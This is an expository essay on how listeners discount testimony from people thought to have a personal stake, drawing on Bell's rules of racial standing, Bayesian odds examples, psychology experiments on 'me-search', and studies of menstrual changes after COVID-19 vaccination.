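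One of Collins's examples fits quieting well. Black descendants of Sally Hemings, a woman whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, said for generations that he had fathered her children. Her son Madison said so in print in 1873. Most historians preferred the word of Jefferson's white grandchildren, who attributed the children to his nephews. In 1997 the legal historian Annette Gordon-Reed showed that these historians had doubted the Hemings family's testimony for faults they forgave in the white family's.

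Dotson illustrates smothering with an experience of the writer Cassandra Byers Harvin. A white woman in a public library asked Harvin what she was working on, and Harvin said it was about raising Black sons in this society. The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons, in a tone that suggested Harvin was making something out of nothing. Harvin pretended to be short of time and left. Dotson calls such a silence smothering only if the testimony is risky to give, the audience has shown that it can't understand it, and this failure to understand comes from a harmful kind of ignorance. Without these conditions, one could attribute any silence to the listener.

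The speaker-swap test can't detect smothering, because Harvin never made her statement. To detect it, researchers would have to ask people what they had decided not to say.

People sometimes withhold information to protect their own group. When Crenshaw tried to get Los Angeles domestic violence figures by precinct, the police department would not release them. A representative told her that domestic violence activists feared opponents would use the figures to dismiss the violence as a minority problem. Some people in minority communities reportedly objected too, because the figures might make their communities look unusually violent.

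### Bell's rules of racial standing

Derrick Bell, a civil rights lawyer who joined Harvard Law School in 1969 as its first Black professor, set out five Rules of Racial Standing in a chapter of *Faces at the Bottom of the Well* (1992), a book that mixes fiction with legal argument. In law, standing is the right to bring a case, and a court grants it only to someone with a personal stake in the outcome. Bell complained that when Black people talk publicly about racism, their stake counts against them.

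In *How People of Color Should Re-Interpret the Rules of Race*, the writer Donald Earl Collins (2010) quotes five rules about how Black people's statements are received. The first is that listeners treat what Black people say about race as "special pleading", whatever the speaker's experience or expertise. The second is that Black victims of racism are less effective witnesses than white people, because many assume that Black people can't be objective about race. The third is that a Black person who publicly criticizes other Black people for upsetting white people gains "enhanced standing", even if the critic knows little about the subject. The fourth is that white people who are outraged by what a Black speaker says look for other Black people to condemn it, and give those who do even more standing. The fifth is that people who understand the rules can predict how they will work but can't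 repeal them.

Bell illustrated his rules but did not measure how often they hold. The second and third could also come from a sensible habit. People give extra weight to someone who speaks against their own interest, as when a tobacco company admits that smoking kills. A white witness to racism and a Black critic of Black people both seem to be doing that. But this habit can't excuse the first rule, since a white person who says that racism is over may have a stake too. Listeners also have to guess what a speaker's interest is, and a Black author who attacks affirmative action may benefit by selling many books.

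In *Derrick Bell's Radical Realism*, the law professor Tracy Higgins (1992) accepts the first rule and explains it by the unmarked default. If only people of color are seen as having a race, only they seem to be pleading for one. She objects to how Bell uses the third rule. His examples of enhanced standing included Ntozake Shange and Alice Walker, Black women who had written about abuse by Black men. Higgins argues that Bell treated race as the main question and slighted differences within the Black community. She adds that because Bell believed racism was permanent, Black women could not be expected to wait for it to end before criticizing sexism within that community. And if white people will misuse whatever Black people say, as Bell seemed to think, she saw no reason to prefer silence. In Dotson's terms, Bell's warning gives Black women a reason to smother their own testimony.

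### Ida B. Wells and the white newspapers

A century before Bell wrote his second rule, the journalist Ida B. Wells found a way to work around it. In March 1892 a white mob in Memphis lynched three Black men, including a close friend of hers. White Southerners commonly defended lynching as a punishment for rape. After Wells questioned this defense in her newspaper, another mob wrecked its office, and she continued her work from the North.

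Ida B. Wells built her case against lynching on the lists that the *Chicago Tribune*, a white newspaper, published every year with the reason given for each killing, rather than on her own inquiries and Black witnesses. In *Southern Horrors* (1892) she reported that mobs had killed 728 Black people in eight years and had accused only a third of them of rape. In *A Red Record* (1895) she explained that she kept to cases the *Tribune* vouched for "in order to be safe from the charge of exaggeration".

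Her argument works even for a reader who distrusts her, because the defense fails for two-thirds of the killings even if every accusation was true. The *Tribune*'s figures showed how many victims the mobs had accused of rape but not how many of these accusations were false, so she had to look into individual cases. Here too she quoted white Southern papers where she could. The figures didn't protect Wells from attack, and in 1894 *The New York Times* called her "slanderous and nasty-minded".

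### A Swede and an encyclopedia

In the late 1930s the Carnegie Corporation, a wealthy American foundation, hired the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal to direct a major study of Black Americans. Its president, Frederick Keppel, explained the choice in the foreword to the resulting book, *An American Dilemma* (1944). He wrote that the United States had plenty of competent scholars on the subject, but emotions ran so high that he wanted a fresh mind, "uninfluenced by traditional attitudes or by earlier conclusions". He looked only in countries without a tradition of imperialism, so that Black Americans would trust the study too.

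Keppel ruled out white Americans as well as Black ones, so he wasn't simply favoring white scholars over Black ones. But he treated knowledge of the subject as a source of bias, and he assumed that a white European had no side in a question about race. Myrdal disagreed, arguing in an appendix to the book that social science can't be free of values and that researchers should state theirs openly. He also relied heavily on Black researchers, including the political scientist Ralph Bunche.

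W. E. B. Du Bois, who had been publishing studies of Black Americans since the 1890s and had once argued for keeping values out of science, was seeking money in the same years for an *Encyclopedia of the Negro*. Both Carnegie and the Rockefeller family's General Education Board turned him down. According to the historian Jerry Gershenhorn, the white anthropologist Melville Herskovits quietly worked against the project, arguing that the people behind it were not detached scholars.

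The foundations may have had other reasons for refusing Du Bois. An encyclopedia is expensive, the country was in a depression, and Du Bois was about seventy and had written sympathetically about Marx. The two decisions also concerned different projects, so they can't show how Carnegie would have treated the same proposal from each man. Keppel's foreword is better evidence than the refusal because Keppel, a funder, says there that he considered distance from the subject a qualification. Du Bois praised Myrdal's book when it appeared.

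### Who cites whom

Richard Delgado's *The Imperial Scholar* (1984) looks for the same pattern in footnotes. When Delgado began teaching law in the 1970s, senior colleagues advised him to establish himself in a mainstream field before writing about civil rights. He did so, got tenure, and then asked his research assistant for the twenty or so leading law review articles on civil rights. All the authors were white men, and so were the authors they cited. Yet the country had about a hundred Black, twenty-five Hispanic and ten Native American law professors, many of whom wrote on the subject. He and the assistant drew a diagram of who cited whom and found about a dozen men citing one another.

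One of them showed him a draft with the claim that unequal treatment can leave a person with a "withered self-concept". The footnote cited another white law professor and none of the Black psychologists and psychiatrists who had studied the matter. When asked why, the author said that the law professor's sentence was "so elegant".

Delgado argues that the omissions changed the content of the field. White authors mostly defended affirmative action as useful to society or as a fair way to share wealth, while minority authors more often called it reparation for past wrongs. He rejects the explanation that minority scholars wrote badly, because other specialists cited them when they wrote on labor law or housing. He also rejects the idea that they were too angry to be objective, since that "presupposes that white writers have no vested interest in the status quo". He attributes the omissions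 instead to white scholars' unconscious wish to stay in control, but offers little evidence for this.

He admits that this was no scientific study, and interpreting it requires knowing how much of the literature minority scholars had written. If they wrote 5 percent of the serious articles, twenty leading articles would all have white authors about 36 percent of the time by chance alone, compared with about 1 percent of the time if they wrote 20 percent. The footnotes are stronger evidence than the list of authors because twenty articles contain many hundreds of citations, though older and more famous work is cited more often whoever wrote it.

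In 1989 Randall Kennedy, a Black law professor at Harvard, published the best-known reply, "Racial Critiques of Legal Academia". He objected that Delgado had shown that articles went uncited but not that they deserved citation, which would have required comparing particular works on their merits. He also refused to treat a scholar's race as a credential. That second objection counts most against Delgado's proposal that white liberals should stop making careers in civil rights scholarship and leave room for minority authors. Under Bell's third rule, white readers would give Kennedy's article extra weight. They may have done so, but that is no reason to think his argument is wrong.

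Delgado returned to the subject in 1992 and reported that leading authors had begun to cite minority scholars, though often only in passing. In a footnote to his original article, he complicates his larger charge by saying that in social science, minority status was "virtually a presumption of expertise" on minority communities. He was relying on his own experience. Patricia Hill Collins, writing from inside sociology two years after that article, describes something close to the opposite, and neither of them measured it.

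### Relativism and standards

If Black women have one set of criteria for knowledge and white male academics have another, each group's claims seem to be true by its own criteria. Like MacKinnon, Black women would then have no shared standard for saying that sociologists had described them wrongly. The philosopher Susan Haack raised a related objection to feminist theories of knowledge in the 1990s, arguing that standards of good evidence belong to neither sex.

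Some of what Collins writes invites the objection that she is a relativist. She says that it may be fruitless to translate certain ideas from one framework into the other, and that Black women might spend their time better on tools for resisting subordination than on universal claims. But she ends by arguing that an idea belongs among "the most objective truths" when Black women, Black men, white women, white men and other groups each test it in their own way and all find it true.

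Agreement between groups is a respectable test of a claim, and scientists use something like it when they measure the same quantity with different instruments. Agreement counts most when the methods are independent and so unlikely to share an error. But it can't be what makes a claim objective, because then any one group could stop a true claim from being objective by rejecting it.

In 1998 Eugene Foster and colleagues tested the families involved in the Hemings case by comparing the Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, of male-line descendants. A descendant of Hemings's youngest son, Eston, matched the Jefferson line and did not match the nephews whom Jefferson's white grandchildren had blamed. The test alone can't tell Thomas Jefferson from his male-line relatives, but records place him at Monticello, his plantation, when Hemings conceived each of her known children, and most historians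 now accept that he was the father. The claim was just as true when white historians rejected it. The same test did not support the Woodsons, another Black family with a tradition of descent from Jefferson, so always believing Black witnesses would also have led to a mistake.

The criticism that these standards are lower is strongest when applied to personal accountability. The students who wanted to know about a scholar's marriage before reading his argument were judging a claim by who made it, and Black scholars object when white colleagues do this to them. Character and experience are relevant when we have to take someone's word for something, and courts let lawyers question witnesses about both. They matter much less when the author lays out the evidence and reasoning for anyone to check.

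The other criteria don't have to lower standards, and dialogue might have raised them. Jefferson's grandson and granddaughter each named a different nephew of his as the father of Hemings's children. Ruth Shays's forebears, who made people tell their part many times, would have questioned them about the contradiction.

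## How listeners infer a stake from a researcher's identity

According to Derrick Bell's first rule, listeners hear special pleading when Black people talk about race. A listener may reach this conclusion by noticing which group the speaker belongs to and assuming that its members would gain if others accepted the claim. She then believes the claim less than she would if it came from someone with nothing to gain.

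Suppose a sociologist reports that landlords turn away Black tenants more often than white tenants with the same income. If he is Black, a listener may suspect that he wanted to find this, even if she thinks he is honest and good at his job. She might readily believe him about traffic accidents. But she is only guessing at what he hoped to find, and the result may have dismayed him.

If a researcher who studies racial discrimination by landlords is white, a listener may never guess that he has a stake in the subject, even though this discrimination leaves white tenants with more apartments to choose from.

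In their study of how people judge sources of information, the psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separated a source's expertise from its bias. An expert's reports agree closely with later checks, while a biased source's reports tend to miss the truth in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased but still useful, because its owner can subtract two. She can't correct for an error that changes every morning. A speaker's group can affect how listeners judge both expertise and bias. A listener may think that a Black sociologist leans toward finding discrimination and also that he knows more about it than his white colleagues do.

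### The discount in numbers

Suppose a listener wants to know whether a company has a pattern of promoting men ahead of equally good women. She starts with a probability of 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7. A woman who worked in the personnel department says the company does this, and a man who worked there just as long says it doesn't.

If the source seems disinterested, the listener gives its report a weight of 8 to 1, meaning she thinks the source is eight times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. If the source seems to have an interest, she gives the report a weight of only 2 to 1. Following Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, she multiplies her odds that the claim is true by the weight of each report.

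If the listener discounts neither researcher, the woman's yes moves the listener's odds from 3:7 to 24:7, and the man's no moves them to 24:56, which equals 3:7. If the listener discounts both, the odds move to 6:7 and then to 6:14, which also equals 3:7. If the listener discounts only the woman, the odds end at 6:56, and the listener's belief falls from 0.30 to about 0.10.

So she thinks better of the company after hearing two equally well-placed people contradict each other than she did before either spoke. She may not notice the error, because she has a reason for doubting the woman and simply believed the man. The error also grows with more reports. If three women and three men independently make the same conflicting reports, her belief falls below 0.01.

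A listener may also think a woman is better placed to see how the company treats women, and so give her report more weight.

| What the listener does | Woman's yes | Man's no | Belief in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts neither or both | equal weight | equal weight | 0.30 |
| Discounts only the woman | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.10 |
| Discounts only the woman, but doubles her weight for inside knowledge | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.18 |
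| Discounts only the woman, but multiplies her weight by four for inside knowledge | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the credit for inside knowledge exactly cancels the discount, so the listener seems to treat the two witnesses alike even though she discounts only the woman. If she thinks the woman's knowledge is worth four times as much, her belief should have ended higher. It would have risen to 0.63 if she had given the woman this credit and discounted either both witnesses or neither.

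### A judge's sex and a law firm's objection

A listener who discounts the woman but not the man could justify this by saying that the man had nothing to gain. In 1975 a Wall Street law firm made a similar argument about a judge.

Diane Blank sued the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell for discriminating against women. The case went to Constance Baker Motley, a former civil rights lawyer who in 1966 had become the first Black woman to serve as a federal judge. The firm asked her to step aside, arguing that she would identify with people who had suffered discrimination because of their sex or race. Motley refused. If a judge's background, sex or race were enough to remove her, she wrote in *Blank v. Sullivan & Cromwell*, "no judge on this court could hear this case", since all of them had been lawyers and were "of a sex".

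The firm treated Motley's sex as a source of bias but apparently did not consider that a male judge's sex could bias him too. A man on that court might well have begun his career at a firm that hired hardly any women, and still have had friends there. Motley's argument shows that the firm could not apply its rule consistently, because the rule would also have removed whoever replaced her. Sex may still influence a judge's decisions, possibly every judge's.

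A year earlier, Judge Leon Higginbotham had refused a similar request from a union accused of race discrimination, which had objected to a speech he gave to a group of Black historians. He pointed out that Black lawyers had long argued such cases before white judges without asking them to step aside.

The objection is stronger when the particular judge might gain from the ruling. Judge Vaughn Walker struck down California's ban on same-sex marriage in 2010, and after retiring he spoke publicly about his long relationship with a man. Defenders of the ban asked another judge, James Ware, to throw out the ruling because Walker might want to marry and so benefit from it. Ware refused. The ban's defenders had also argued that same-sex marriage would damage marriage between men and women, and if that were true, a married straight judge would have had a stake in the case too.

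### What readers infer from a partner's name

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary readers infer a stake from a researcher's identity. Psychologists themselves use the word "me-search", often disparagingly, for research on a group the researcher belongs to or a problem the researcher has. In *Rethinking Psychology's Attitudes About "Me Search"*, Andrew Devendorf, who studies depression and has a family history of it, describes how psychologists banter about such work in private.

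Thai, Lizzio-Wilson and Selvanathan (2021), in *Public perceptions of prejudice research*, ran three survey experiments with 1,317 participants in all, on research about weight stigma, racism and sexism. Participants thought that researchers who studied prejudice against their own group had more insight and expertise, which increased trust in the research, but also suspected them of having a personal agenda, which reduced it.

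In *More Biased, Yet More Informed?*, Meral, Moss-Racusin and van der Toorn (2025) showed participants invented profiles with photographs. Some participants read about a Black researcher who studied racism, and others about a Black researcher who studied ageism. Because all the researchers in the profiles studied some form of prejudice, the results could not show how readers would have treated the same Black researcher if his topic had nothing to do with prejudice.

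Meral and colleagues added that comparison, using sexual orientation instead of race. They ran three experiments with 823 British participants, who read what seemed to be a forum post by a graduate student looking for an apartment. The student, Daniel, mentioned his research topic and a partner, named Noah in one version and Sophia in another. The partner's name was the only clue to whether Daniel was queer or straight.

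In the first experiment, 235 people read about a queer or straight man or woman who studied bias against queer people. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the queer researchers as more biased than the straight ones (4.43 against 3.30 for the men, 4.26 against 3.53 for the women) and as somewhat better informed (about 5.0 against 4.5). The researcher's gender made no significant difference. The widest gap was in how much readers expected the researcher to benefit personally from the work (about 5.2 for queer researchers against 4.1 for straight ones). Expected benefit comes close to a direct measure of perceived stake, which readers inferred from the name of the researcher's partner.

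They might simply have distrusted queer people, so in the next experiment, with 270 participants, Meral and colleagues also varied Daniel's topic. He studied either bias against queer people or attentional bias, which concerns what people notice and overlook.

| Daniel | Seems biased | Seems informed | Seems to benefit personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queer, studies bias against queer people | 4.12 | 5.11 | 5.09 |
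| Queer, studies attention | 3.50 | 5.01 | 4.73 |
| Straight, studies bias against queer people | 3.36 | 4.27 | 3.89 |
| Straight, studies attention | 3.33 | 4.97 | 4.54 |

Readers rated the queer researcher who studied bias against queer people as more biased than each of the other three, by 0.85 to 1.08 standard deviations, a large effect. The other three did not differ significantly from one another. Readers were therefore responding to the combination of researcher and topic, as we would expect if they were inferring a stake. But his rating of 4.12 is close to the middle of the scale, so they did not think he was extremely biased.

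The straight researcher who studied bias against queer people faced a different disadvantage, because readers thought he was the least informed of the four. They also thought he had the least to gain, even less than a straight man studying attention. They seem not to have considered that a straight person could have a stake in the results.

The third experiment, with 318 people, tested whether researchers can seem less biased by saying their motives are neutral. Daniel always studied bias against queer people, and he said that either social justice or neutral, theoretical questions drove his work. For the straight Daniel, declaring neutrality instead of advocacy lowered the bias rating from 3.65 to 3.03. For the queer Daniel, it lowered the rating from 4.17 to 3.94, which was not a significant drop. The difference between the two drops was not significant either (p = .09), so the experiment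 does not establish that only straight researchers can seem more neutral by saying they are. There is better evidence that readers thought a queer researcher who declared neutrality was no less biased than a straight researcher who declared advocacy.

Meral and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants in each experiment, mostly for misremembering details such as the partner's gender or the research topic. Their preregistered plans for the first two experiments did not include these exclusions. Excluding people after they have read the post can upset the balance that random assignment creates. It also means that the results describe attentive readers, and someone who doesn't notice that Daniel's partner is named Noah will not infer anything from it.

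Readers did not expect the queer researcher to do worse work or cut more corners. They may have discounted the person rather than the research, although the post gave them almost no research to judge.

### Biased, expert and equally persuasive

*Biased, but expert* (Wallace, Craig and Wegener, 2024) compared members of stigmatized groups who advocated for their own group with outsiders who advocated for it. Across six studies, people saw the members as more biased but also as more expert on social justice. Three of the studies also measured persuasion and found the two kinds of advocate about equally persuasive, because the members' perceived expertise offset their perceived bias.

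Equal persuasion fits the last row of the table about the personnel department. If members of a group know more about how others treat it, listeners should find them more persuasive than outsiders, so equal persuasion means they have lost part of their advantage. If they only seem to know more, listeners overrate both their knowledge and their bias, and the two mistakes happen to cancel. Participants predicted that the stigmatized advocate would be more effective, so they apparently did not realize how much the suspicion of bias would count against that advocate.

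In some settings, members of stigmatized groups are more persuasive than other people. In one experiment in *The persuasive "power" of stigma?* (2011), assistants in wheelchairs collected more for charity than assistants in ordinary chairs. In another, white participants changed their private opinions more after an in-person appeal from a Black speaker than from a white one. They had nodded and agreed more with the Black speaker to seem agreeable. When participants watched the appeals on video, the difference disappeared. A researcher probably can't count on this politeness from readers who know her only from a journal article.

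### The reader's own sympathies

Readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same information, and an average can hide this. *When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two experiments with 621 people, mostly women and mostly with a university background. Participants read a research proposal by a fictional Dr. Lohr, whose gender the text didn't specify. In the first experiment, Dr. Lohr wanted to study how people react to queer colleagues at work. In one version of the proposal, Dr. Lohr mentioned being homosexual and personally affected by the research. In the other, Dr. Lohr mentioned being neither.

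On average, the 314 participants trusted the personally affected Dr. Lohr slightly more than the unaffected one (4.92 against 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 6, d = 0.33), but expected the future findings to be about equally credible from both. The second result averaged two opposite reactions. Participants whose attitudes toward queer people were one standard deviation more positive than the sample's average expected more credible findings from the affected researcher, by about half a standard deviation. Those one standard deviation below the average expected less credible ones, by a little over a third of a standard deviation.

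Attitudes in this sample were so favorable that participants one standard deviation below the average still scored slightly on the friendly side of the scale. So mildly supportive readers also discounted the affected researcher's future findings.

Altenmüller and colleagues repeated the experiment with 307 people and a proposal about how people see vegans, a topic that divided opinion more. The pattern was the same, but the penalty was larger. Participants with favorable attitudes to veganism expected the findings to be about a third of a standard deviation more credible if Dr. Lohr was vegan, while those with unfavorable attitudes expected them to be nearly two-thirds less credible. Participants extended these judgments to the whole field of research on veganism. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for whether participants were vegan, so people weren't only defending their own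 group.

Readers with different opinions will reasonably disagree about whom to trust. If someone tells me the moon landings were faked, I learn something about how reliable he is. But Dr. Lohr had not reported any findings, so the readers must have been guessing what a queer or vegan researcher would find, or reacting to the kind of person Dr. Lohr was.

On average, readers in these experiments did not penalize me-search, whereas readers in the British experiments thought queer researchers clearly more biased. The results may differ partly because the questions did, since a reader can think a researcher biased and still trust him for knowing the subject. The descriptions also differed, as the unaffected Dr. Lohr openly mentioned not being homosexual, while the straight Daniel only mentioned Sophia. Stating the majority position may have reminded readers that the unaffected researcher had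 a position too, though neither team tested this.

The vegan experiment ended with an open question about the researcher's personal involvement. Of the comments, 48 percent were negative and 17 percent positive, and the most common worry was bias. Yet the same participants' ratings showed no average penalty for personal involvement, so asking people directly whether a personal connection is a problem may exaggerate how much they hold it against a particular researcher.

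Professional psychologists make similar judgments. In *Stigmatizing Our Own*, Devendorf, Victor and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,776 faculty members, students and others in North American doctoral programs in clinical, counseling and school psychology. More than half had done research on a topic they had a personal connection to, and those from minority backgrounds were more likely to have done so. Respondents who had never done such research judged it more harshly. Respondents as a whole were also harder on researchers with a personal connection to depression, suicide or schizophrenia than on those with a personal connection to cancer.

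### Gender and race at the same time

Most of these experiments varied one identity at a time, so they did not test the intersectional treatment that Crenshaw described. In *From "Mesearch" to "Wesearch"*, Thai and Grand'Pierre (2026) take up this problem for researchers who study the intersecting disadvantages they face themselves, such as a Black woman studying discrimination against Black women.

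In *Race and gender biases persist in public perceptions of scientists' credibility*, Eom, Molder and colleagues (2025) showed 1,637 American adults, nearly half of them Black, a one-minute video in which an actor playing a scientist introduced a film about gene editing. The scientist was a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man, and the film was about either a Black boy with sickle cell anemia or a white girl with albinism. Viewers then rated the scientist's warmth and competence from 0 to 6.

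Black women received the lowest competence ratings, averaging 2.99, compared with 4.37 for white men, 4.76 for Black men and 4.90 for white women. Their average was 2.29 when they introduced the film about the white girl and 3.68 when they introduced the film about the Black boy. Black men were also rated higher with the film about the Black boy. The viewers' own race, gender and politics made no significant difference.

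If these numbers are right, listeners were not judging by race alone or by gender alone, since Black men and white women both did better than white men. *Intersectional Bias in First Impressions of Competence*, a series of five smaller studies with 582 participants in all, also reports that people rated Black men and white women above white men. Both results conflict with the idea that listeners rate everyone else below white men.

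The ratings of Black women should be read with more caution. Eom and colleagues report an overall average of about 4.8 for the three competence questions, but the averages for the four groups of scientists come to only about 4.3. Even the three groups other than Black women average less than 4.7. Random assignment should make the groups about equal in size, so these figures can't all be right. One possible cause is that someone counted blank answers as zeros. The study also used only two actors for each combination of race and gender, so one stiff performance could lower a whole group's ratings.

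The experiment also did not measure what viewers thought the scientists stood to gain. A low competence rating differs from a suspicion of bias, though both can count against the same speaker. Black scientists may have received better ratings with the sickle cell film because viewers credited them with inside knowledge, as readers did with queer researchers. The film did not require viewers to accept that anyone had treated Black people unfairly, so they may have had less reason to suspect an agenda.

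### When a stake is a good reason for doubt

A definite personal gain is a better reason to doubt a researcher's findings than membership in a group that might gain. Similarly, a US federal judge who owns even one share in a company must generally step aside from its cases, but a judge does not have to step aside from a sex discrimination case because she is a woman.

A judge learns nothing about who is right from owning a share in a company, but she might learn something from having worked as a woman in a law firm. That makes group membership harder to deal with than a financial interest. Suppose 60 percent of a firm's women and 40 percent of its men say that it discriminates. The women may exaggerate, the men may not see what happens to their colleagues, or both may be true. The gap doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. A listener who treats it as a measure of the women's bias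 has assumed that the men are neutral.

It also matters whether someone gains from being believed or from being right. A cancer researcher with cancer wants a treatment that works, and convincing colleagues that a useless drug works would do her no good. This may be why psychologists were more tolerant of personal connections to cancer, though prejudice about mental illness could also explain the difference. A researcher from a group that faces discrimination has both kinds of interest. She may benefit if people believe an employer discriminates, but if the real cause is something else, such as an unexamined transfer rule, she also benefits from finding that out.

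When stakes are unequal, the discounts should be too. In the personnel department, the woman may hope for a promotion, while the man may lose nothing if the company changes its rules. If the listener gives the woman's report 2 to 1 and the man's 5 to 1, the listener's belief falls to about 0.15. This would be reasonable if the listener had actually compared what each of them stands to gain. A manager whose own promotion decisions are in question might deserve the larger discount.

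A stake should also change how a listener reacts to only one of the possible answers. Suppose the woman always reports a pattern when there is one, and also reports a pattern half of the time when there isn't. Her yes then favors a pattern by 2 to 1. But her no would show that there is no pattern, because she never says no when there is one. The same reasoning can explain the extra credit that critics of their own group receive under Bell's third rule.

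Discounting every speaker equally is fair to them, but it loses information. If the woman and the man both say that the company discriminates, a listener who discounts neither of them raises her probability that it does from 0.30 to 0.96, while one who discounts both raises it only to 0.63. The more she discounts what they say, the closer she stays to her earlier belief, which may have come from people she never thought to question.

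If the woman hands over the promotion records, the listener can count the promotions herself. The woman's stake then becomes a reason to check the records carefully rather than to doubt what they show. The listener will still have to decide which men and women were equally good, and the company's managers may have written the performance ratings she relies on.

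## How reported experience gets classed as anecdote

When a woman hands over her employer's promotion records, a skeptical listener can check the numbers. She usually has no such records to show when she says that a medicine changed her periods or that she is in more pain than her doctor thinks. Listeners call her report an anecdote, meaning that it proves little. They are often right, but sometimes she has no better evidence only because nobody looked for any.

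### What anecdotes are worth

Anecdotes are poor evidence that one thing caused another. People who had a striking experience are more likely to talk about it than people who didn't. Someone who has just read that a drug causes headaches will also recall her own headaches more easily. The worst problem is usually the lack of a comparison group, without which the listener can't tell how often the same thing happens anyway.

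*Association Between Menstrual Cycle Length and Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Vaccination*, by Edelman, Boniface and colleagues, used data from people who log their periods in an app called Natural Cycles. It examined one cycle for each of 1,556 unvaccinated Americans, and 4.3 percent of those cycles were at least eight days longer or shorter than the person's recent average. At that rate, if doctors injected a million such people with salt water, about 43,000 would soon have a period at least eight days early or late, and many would blame the injection.

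Anecdotes are useful for noticing things that nobody thought to measure. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* about severe defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a drug for sleeplessness and morning sickness. He had no control group, but the defects were so rare that a few cases among mothers who had taken the same drug were alarming, and he was right to suspect it. Years later he raised a similar alarm about another drug, and a tribunal found that he had falsified data.

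Journals call a doctor's description of a few patients a case report, but when the patients describe themselves online, people call it an anecdote. The difference is partly fair, because the doctor has examined the patients and can rule out some other causes. But a case report has no comparison group either, and it depends on what the patients said and on whether the doctor thought the case worth writing down.

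### How missing data come to count as evidence

Researchers have a typical subject in mind when they decide what to measure. If that subject never experiences a certain effect, they don't ask about it, just as biologists who tested only male animals could not detect effects that occur only in females. People who do experience the effect can offer only their own accounts. Experts discount these accounts because no study supports them, and funders then see little reason to pay for one. The lack of research, which began as an oversight, becomes an argument that the effect doesn't exist.

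The argument is bad because "no study shows this" can mean either that researchers looked and found nothing or that they never looked. Suppose researchers who ask about a side effect would detect it nine times out of ten if it were real. If they ask and find nothing, the odds that it is real should fall to roughly a tenth of what they were. If they never ask, the odds shouldn't change, because they would find nothing whether or not the side effect was real.

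### Periods after COVID-19 vaccination

In early 2021, people began to report unexpectedly heavy or irregular bleeding after a COVID-19 vaccine. According to *Investigating trends in those who experience menstrual bleeding changes after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination* (Lee, Junkins and colleagues, 2022), doctors and public health experts hurried to tell the media that there was "no data" or "no biological mechanism" to support a link. Others attributed the changes to stress.

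There were no data on menstrual changes because the vaccine trials had not collected any. The large trials enrolled about as many women as men, but they asked everyone the same questions, about things like fever and fatigue, and usually followed these reactions closely for only seven days. These questions suited people who don't menstruate. Vaccine trials do record a volunteer's last period, but this is to avoid vaccinating anyone who is pregnant. In 1913, a study of typhoid vaccine had reported menstrual irregularities in more than half of its female sample. Lee and colleagues also describe plausible mechanisms, since vaccines cause inflammation and the lining of the uterus has to control inflammation and bleeding to repair itself.

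The official systems for reporting side effects were not much help. The American system, which doesn't ask about periods, had received fewer than 200 menstrual reports by May 2021, and the British one had more than 30,000 by September. The British regulator said that its data did not support a link between vaccination and menstrual changes, because the reports were few compared with the number of people vaccinated and with how common menstrual problems are. That was the right comparison, but the figures were too poor to settle the question, since people report only what they suspect is a side effect and think worth the trouble. The reproductive specialist Victoria Male called instead for comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, according to *Link between menstrual changes after covid-19 vaccination is plausible*, BMJ Group's 2021 summary of her editorial.

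Katharine Lee and Kathryn Clancy, two of the survey's researchers, had noticed changes in their own periods after vaccination, so their study was me-search. They put a questionnaire online in April 2021, and more than 92,000 people submitted it within twelve weeks. The researchers analyzed 39,129 responses from fully vaccinated people who had not had COVID-19. Among those with regular periods, 42 percent reported a heavier flow and 44 percent no change. More than half of those who noticed a change after the first dose noticed it over a week later, when trial staff would normally have stopped asking about symptoms.

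Lee and colleagues state that their percentages can't show how common the changes were. Many people found the survey by searching online for an explanation of their own symptoms, and it included nobody unvaccinated. Of the 238 respondents past menopause who were not taking hormones, 66 percent reported bleeding, but this doesn't show that two-thirds of vaccinated older women bled. The survey was useful because it showed other researchers what to look for.

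Edelman and colleagues had better data because app users had recorded their periods as they happened, so the data did not depend on memory. They compared each person's cycle at vaccination with her three previous cycles, and then compared that change with the change in unvaccinated users. They later repeated the analysis worldwide in *Association between menstrual cycle length and covid-19 vaccination* (2022). *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study*, by a separate team, used another app's data and compared people's vaccination cycles with their earlier ones. *Menstrual disturbance associated with COVID-19 vaccines*, by Dorjee, Sadoff and colleagues (2025), pooled such studies.

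| Study | People | Longer cycle, first dose | Longer cycle, second dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, United States | 3,959 | 0.64 days | 0.79 days |
| Edelman and colleagues, worldwide | 19,622 | 0.71 days | 0.56 days |
| Apple Women’s Health Study, mRNA vaccines | 9,652 | 0.50 days | 0.39 days |
| Dorjee and colleagues, pooled | up to 30,320 | 0.34 days | 0.62 days |

The effect of vaccination on cycle length was real, small and usually gone by the next cycle. The average change was less than a day, but some people had larger changes. In the worldwide data, people who received both doses within one cycle had a cycle 3.7 days longer. *Timing of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) vaccination and effects on menstrual cycle* (2024) traced the lengthening to vaccination in the first half of the cycle. Among people vaccinated in that half, 6.8 percent had a change of eight days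 or more, compared with 5.0 percent of unvaccinated people.

But most of the public reports had been about heavier bleeding, and the evidence for that is weaker. Neither of Edelman's studies found that periods lasted longer. *COVID-19 and abnormal uterine bleeding*, a review, describes a study of 9,555 app users in which about 34.5 percent of the unvaccinated reported more bleeding than before, and the share among the vaccinated was only about four percentage points higher. The questions differed from those in the online survey, but the figure suggests that most of that survey's 42 percent would have had a heavier period anyway. Dorjee and colleagues found a 7 to 9 percent higher risk of heavier flow, which was not statistically significant, and judged the menstrual effects overall "likely clinically unmeaningful".

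Official bodies and their researchers still disagreed. In October 2022 a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended listing heavy menstrual bleeding as a side effect of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, with an unknown frequency. According to EMA's *COVID-19 vaccines safety update* (2022), the committee had reviewed almost 9,000 reports, and a few people had bled heavily after one dose and again after the next. Repeated bleeding is better evidence than a single episode because the person can compare the two episodes.

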